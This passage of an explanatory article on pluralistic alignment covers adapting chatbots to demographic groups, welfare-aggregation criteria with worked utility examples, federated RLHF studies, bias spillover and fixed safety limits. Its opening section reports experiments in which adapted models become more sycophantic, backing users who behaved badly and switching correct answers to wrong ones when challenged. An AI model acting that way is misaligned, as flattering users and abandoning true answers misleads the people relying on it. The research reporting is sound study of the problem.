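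The researchers then tested the models on new survey questions and on unrelated tasks that did not state the user's group. One task used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged every poster to be at fault, so strong emotional support from the model counted as sycophantic. In another task, the model answered a factual question and the user then asked whether it was sure. The table shows average results across the four models.

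| Group the model adapted to | Match with group's views, before | Match with group's views, after | Emotional support, 1–5 | Answers changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 2.9 | 10% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 2.7 | 13% |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 2.8 | 13% |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 2.8 | 12% |

The same amount of training helped some groups much more than others. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and adaptation roughly doubled the gap. They matched women slightly less well than men before adaptation, but better afterward. Zhao and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily unfair, because one group's answers may be less consistent or further from what the model already does. But a developer who gave every group the same amount of training could not assume that they had all benefited equally.

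The effects on sycophancy also differed. Adapting to Democrats made three of the four models more supportive of people who had behaved badly, while adapting to Republicans made all four less so. But the models adapted to Democrats were better at defending correct answers. A single sycophancy score would have hidden this, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Three of the seven aspects of sycophancy that the team measured varied between groups by more than chance would predict: emotional support and two measures of how models react when a user challenges an answer.

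Some of these changes may reflect values the models learned from the survey answers rather than greater sycophancy. In one post, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The Democratic version of one model called him a concerned parent but questioned his decision, while the Republican version sided with him. Each reply matched the views in the data used to train that version.

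Adding the user's group to the prompt, without any training, hardly improved the match with the group's views but changed the models' behaviour on the other tasks, so users could get side effects with little benefit. Zhao and colleagues trained each adapted model only once, so some of the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance. Training only on each group's most popular answer leaves out minorities within the group, as in the five-country opinion experiment.

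### Answers that everyone shares

Separate answers are a poor solution for questions of fact. If some people prefer a false answer about vaccines, a group-conditioned policy would always give it to the people most inclined to believe it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models should behave consistently when they provide factual information or safety is at stake. They also warn that personalisation on matters of opinion could leave people with less shared information.

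For some tasks, separate answers are impossible. A city that uses a chatbot to write a public notice, or a school that uses one to write a history lesson, needs a single text for readers with different preferences. The same is true of a reply in a group chat. Matching the preferences of the person who typed the request would ignore everyone else who reads the result. The developer then has to choose again between the majority's favourite, a compromise and a rule that protects the worst-served group.

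## What does each criterion cost, and where do they conflict?

Suppose all of a chatbot's users write "I'm struggling with a loss." Of these users, 80% want a secular reply and 20% want a religious one. The model has four possible replies. A is secular, B is religious, C offers comfort that suits both groups fairly well, and D is curt and suits nobody.

| Reply | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average welfare |
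|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the developer knows these utilities, can compare them between groups, and trains without a KL penalty, the criteria from the previous sections lead to very different policies.

| Aim | Replies the model gives | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
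| Highest average welfare | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best result for the worst-served group | Always C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Equality alone | C or D, among others | 0.6 or 0.1 | 0.6 or 0.1 | 0.60 or 0.10 |
| Proportional lottery over first choices | A 80%, B 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Size-weighted Nash welfare | A 50%, C 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Separate answers | A for the majority, B for the minority | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

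Moving from A to C lowers each majority member's utility by 0.4 and raises each minority member's by 0.6. Among 100 people, the majority loses 32 in total and the minority gains 12, so a developer who maximises average welfare stays with A. A developer who follows the worst-group criterion moves to C, because it raises the lowest utility from 0 to 0.6. No mixture of the options raises it further. Tossing a coin between A and B, for example, gives each group an expected utility of only 0.5.

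Equality alone accepts D as readily as C, although everyone is six times better off with C.

If the model gives C with probability $c$ and A the rest of the time, the size-weighted Nash product is $(1-0.4c)^{0.8}(0.6c)^{0.2}$, which is highest at $c=0.5$. There, raising $c$ by one percentage point lowers the majority's utility by 0.5% and raises the minority's by 2%. The majority has four times the weight, so the two effects cancel out.

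The Nash policy makes the minority better off than the lottery does and leaves the majority equally well off. But it never gives B, so it violates population-proportional alignment, which requires every group's favourite to keep some probability. Any policy that meets this requirement here must sometimes give A and sometimes B, and shifting equal probability from each to C would make both groups better off.

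Giving each group its own answer removes the conflict if the system knows which group the user belongs to. If it has to guess, and a wrong guess is worth 0, it must guess correctly more than 60% of the time in each group to beat C for everyone.

These results depend on how good the compromise is. If C were worth 0.85 to everyone, it would also have the highest average welfare and the highest Nash welfare, but the lottery would still never pick it. If C were worth only 0.4, the worst-group criterion would lead to a coin toss between A and B, with an average welfare of 0.5.

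They also depend on the units. Suppose the minority cares ten times as much, so its utilities are 0, 10, 6 and 1. If people always choose the reply they prefer, the votes stay the same. But B now has the highest average welfare, and the worst-group policy gives A 84% of the time and C the rest, because the majority is now the worse-off group. The lottery and the Nash policy don't change.

### One setting from the average to the worst-served group

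A single formula, the *generalized mean*, covers average welfare, size-weighted Nash welfare and the worst-group criterion:

$$W_p(\pi)=\Big(\sum_u w_u\,U_u(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1$$

Here $w_u$ is a group's share and $U_u(\pi)$ is its average utility under the policy. With $p=1$, the formula gives average welfare. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the weighted product used in Nash welfare, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest utility matters. Xiong and Singh use this family to balance qualities of an answer, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, but it works the same way for groups of people. The table gives the best policy in the example for several values of $p$.

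| $p$ | Share of A | Share of C | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 28% | 72% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| −5 | 10% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| −∞ | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The result depends on whether a developer applies the formula to the policy as a whole, as here, or to each reply separately. Xiong and Singh define it for single answers and later apply it to average rewards. If the developer scores each reply separately and always gives the highest-scoring one, the model switches from always giving C to always giving A as $p$ rises past about 0.44, with no gradual shift.

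The formula also requires non-negative utilities with a meaningful zero point, which preference data doesn't provide. Adding 1 to every utility in the example changes the best policy at $p=0$ from an even mix of A and C to always giving A. In their theory, Xiong and Singh fix the zero point by assuming that every reward has the same known average under a baseline policy. This assumption is strong when the rewards belong to groups, because it means the baseline serves every group equally well.

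A developer may find it easier to choose a minimum utility than a value of $p$. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats such a floor as a constraint on maximising total welfare. Meeting the constraint has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. With a floor of 0.3 for the minority, the best policy is again half A and half C, and the minority's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.53. Raising the floor by another 0.1 would lower average welfare by 0.033. People can debate the trade-off when it is expressed as a floor, but somebody still has to choose the number.

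### What the federated studies measured

Real training doesn't follow these curves exactly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared ways of combining groups' rewards, using 2,554 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and treating each country as a group. A small Gemma model had to predict how "a typical group" would answer, without knowing which country would judge the prediction. Each country's reward depended on how well the prediction matched its opinions, as estimated by another model.

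The team trained the model on the average of the countries' rewards, on the lowest reward, or with *adaptive weighting*, which gives more weight to countries that have scored badly so far. If one country's past score is 0.1 below another's, it gets about 2.7 times the weight. To measure equality, they used the fairness index

$$\mathrm{FI}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q\in X}\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_q/\mu_q)^2}$$

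where $X$ is the set of questions and $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' rewards on question $q$. In the example above, C and D both have an index of 1. A has an index of 0.5, the lowest possible with two groups.

In one test, the model ranked the options from most to least popular and received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how many it put in the right place.

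| Weighting | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weighting had the highest index and the highest average, but the worst-served country did best under plain averaging. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst-group score for adaptive weighting, but the results table lists 0.61 as its average score. Training on the lowest reward produced the lowest worst-group score of the three, so aiming at the worst-served group doesn't guarantee that the group benefits. The score may be low because the method ignores every other group's reward at each step, which leaves the model less to learn from.

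*APPA*, by the same team, tests a later version of adaptive weighting with three models and two surveys. The table shows two of the six sets of ranking results.

| Model and groups | Weighting | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, countries | Before training | 0.827 | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| | Average | 0.854 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| | Minimum | 0.873 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
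| | Adaptive | 0.891 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, US demographic groups | Before training | 0.629 | 0.364 | 0.231 |
| | Average | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.270 |
| | Minimum | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| | Adaptive | 0.721 | 0.499 | 0.285 |

For Gemma, both average and minimum weighting raised the fairness index, but the worst-served country's score fell below its starting value. This can happen because the index compares groups on each question, while a group's score is its average over all questions. Suppose two groups get rewards of 1 and 0 on one question, and 0 and 1 on another. Both groups average 0.5, and the index is 0.5. If training changes the rewards to 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second on both questions, the index rises to 0.96, but the second group's average falls to 0.4.

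For Llama, the choice of method depends on the criterion. Adaptive weighting did better on equality and on the average, but minimum weighting did slightly better for the worst-served group. The difference between 0.285 and 0.294 may be chance, because the results have no margins of error.

*APPA* reports that adaptive weighting improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging. The 28% gain was in the Gemma ranking test, where the score was 0.461 with adaptive weighting and 0.359 with averaging. When the same model predicted the share of people choosing each option, the gain was less than 4%, from 0.812 to 0.843.

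Both studies weighted every group equally in the average, whatever its size, so they don't show how much a large majority has to give up to protect a small minority. Critics of the worst-group criterion worry most about that loss to the majority.

### Who decides what counts as a group?

If groups get equal weight, the result depends on how the developer draws the boundaries between them. In the example with four replies, C has the highest equal-weight average, 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A and B. If the developer divides the religious minority into two denominations with identical preferences, each of the three groups gets a third of the weight, B's average rises to 0.67, and the model gives everyone B, the religious reply. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, warns that dividing one perspective in two can increase its influence even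 though nobody has changed their mind.

Weighting groups by size prevents this, and the worst-group criterion is also unaffected when the new groups are identical. But its choice can change sharply when they differ. Suppose C gives one half of the minority a utility of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. As a single group, the minority averages 0.6, and the worst-group criterion selects C. As two groups, the lowest utility from C is 0.3, so a coin toss between A and B does better because it gives everyone 0.5. Recognising the second half as a separate group thus raises its utility by 0.2, but lowers the first half's by 0.4 and the majority's by 0.1.

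A developer who checks only a group's overall result can miss much larger errors about the smaller groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one of which chooses an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that reverses these figures correctly predicts the overall result of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Dividing people into ever finer groups doesn't solve the problem, because the groups become too small to measure reliably. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people in 20 groups of 50, and the true approval rate for an answer is 50% in every group. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 37% by chance alone, and training the model to serve that group better would correct a difference that doesn't exist. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each group and borrowing information from similar groups when one is small.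 They also recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, since a model that produces differences there is stereotyping people.

Equality between broad groups also doesn't guarantee equality between their intersections, as Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. Suppose a reward model is 90% accurate for young women and older men, but 50% accurate for young men and older women. If the four groups are equally large, its accuracy is 70% for women, men, younger people and older people, so a developer who checks only those categories will find no difference.

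### When helping one group harms another

Training for one group can also change how a model treats groups that the developer wasn't thinking about, an effect called *bias spillover*. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with DPO to answer 3,847 gender questions from BBQ correctly, then tested them on all the other BBQ categories. In BBQ, the benchmark from the FARO experiments, the right answer to an ambiguous question is "unknown".

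Overall accuracy rose in every category after the training, but the training may not have helped everyone. The results for questions about physical appearance, such as people's weight, look different when separated by type.

| Model | Change in accuracy, all questions | Ambiguous questions | Questions whose text contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 points | −11.0 points | +25.1 points |
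| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 points | −14.3 points | +20.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 points | −2.4 points | +8.8 points |

The models may have become more likely to name a person, which helps when the text contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't. On ambiguous questions, Llama also did worse on disability (by 4.0 points) and sexual orientation (by 5.6), but better on race (by 11.6). Many of the side effects were good.

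The accuracy figures don't show whether the models' mistakes followed stereotypes, because naming either person in an ambiguous question counts as an error. Qwen's small decline is less certain, since one of the p-values reported for that model is 1.611, and a p-value can't exceed 1. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on the same kind of question makes it hard to separate what the models learned about gender from what they learned about the question format.

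Chand and colleagues found a similar pattern with four quicker methods, which edit a model's weights, adjust its internal activations or add instructions to the prompt. They applied each method to ten models, targeting race, religion, gender or profession. Only 20.6% of the 160 attempts significantly improved the score for the target category, while scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks. The score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence, so some of the decline was lost competence rather than added bias. The religion test had only 78 examples, so large swings are likely.

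Both studies concern the people a model describes rather than annotators or users. But the same gap exists when a model is trained for its users, because the worst-group criterion protects only the groups on the developer's list. If training for women's preferences made answers worse for disabled people, and disability wasn't on the list, the group weights would not adjust to correct this.

### Preferences for harmful or false answers

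The criteria so far take people's utilities as given, so proportional influence and separate answers would both repeat a false claim about vaccines if a group preferred it. If A is the accurate answer, B the false claim and C a vague reply that takes no side, and the utilities are the same as before, the worst-group criterion instead gives everyone the vague reply.

A developer could respond that people's choices are evidence of what is good for them, not the goal itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this distinction and separates people's preferences about their own welfare from their judgements about what is best overall, including what is morally right. Counting everyone equally seems reasonable when people say which tone comforts them, but less so for moral judgements, because most annotators may not notice some form of discrimination and would then outvote the people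 who do.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target. They propose that developers train models to be competent, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, models should adapt to people's language and customs, and to real differences in values, such as how much weight to give family or individual independence.

They argue in part that such limits often serve what people want on reflection. People say they want accurate answers, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them. Someone may prefer the false claim about vaccines because they believe it is true. The accurate answer would then give them the truth they want, even though they voted against it.

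They also argue that large groups can hold harmful preferences too. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In those countries, a model that followed local opinion would endorse hitting children. Fixed limits can therefore protect a minority from the majority. If 80% of users enjoyed jokes that humiliated the other 20%, maximising average welfare could favour the jokes, but a fixed limit would rule them out.

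The floor doesn't clearly exclude all the views that Kazeev and Phan object to, though. They defend it by arguing that each part has an external test: facts for accuracy, results for competence, the model's own beliefs for honesty and predictable rules for lawfulness. They say that values such as gender roles have no such test, and they let models adapt to these values as long as the answers stay accurate, competent, honest and lawful. A model could accurately describe women's legal rights and still recommend that a wife obey her husband. Ruling that out takes a further moral commitment, such as one to equal rights, that a developer can't derive from accuracy or honesty.

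### Who sets the limits?

Such safety commitments could bring back the majority's view after a developer has worked to reduce its influence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that safety rules contain values that developers don't acknowledge as values. These values usually come from a single culture and assume that everyone agrees about what is harmful.

In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of how harmful people judge prompts to be, ratings depended on the person as well as the prompt. Predictions tailored to individuals were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus. All the annotators lived in the United States and judged prompts in English, so the benchmark leaves out differences between countries and languages.

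Limits set by majority vote may be too loose or too strict for a minority. Limits that are too strict are hard to detect with the usual fairness measures. In the example of the user struggling with a loss, the developer might ban religious replies as manipulative. With separate answers, the majority would still get A, but the minority would now get C. The minority's utility would fall from 1 to 0.6, but its regret would be zero, because regret is measured against the best policy the developer allows.

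Kazeev and Phan recommend that developers publish each version of the limits with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They also recommend checking that a model's adapted answers stay above the floor for every demographic group. That check would find answers that are too permissive, but not limits that are too strict. To find overly strict limits, a developer can ask members of each group to compare the model's answers with the ones the limits forbid. In the example, this comparison would reveal the minority's loss of 0.4, and the developer would have to justify it.
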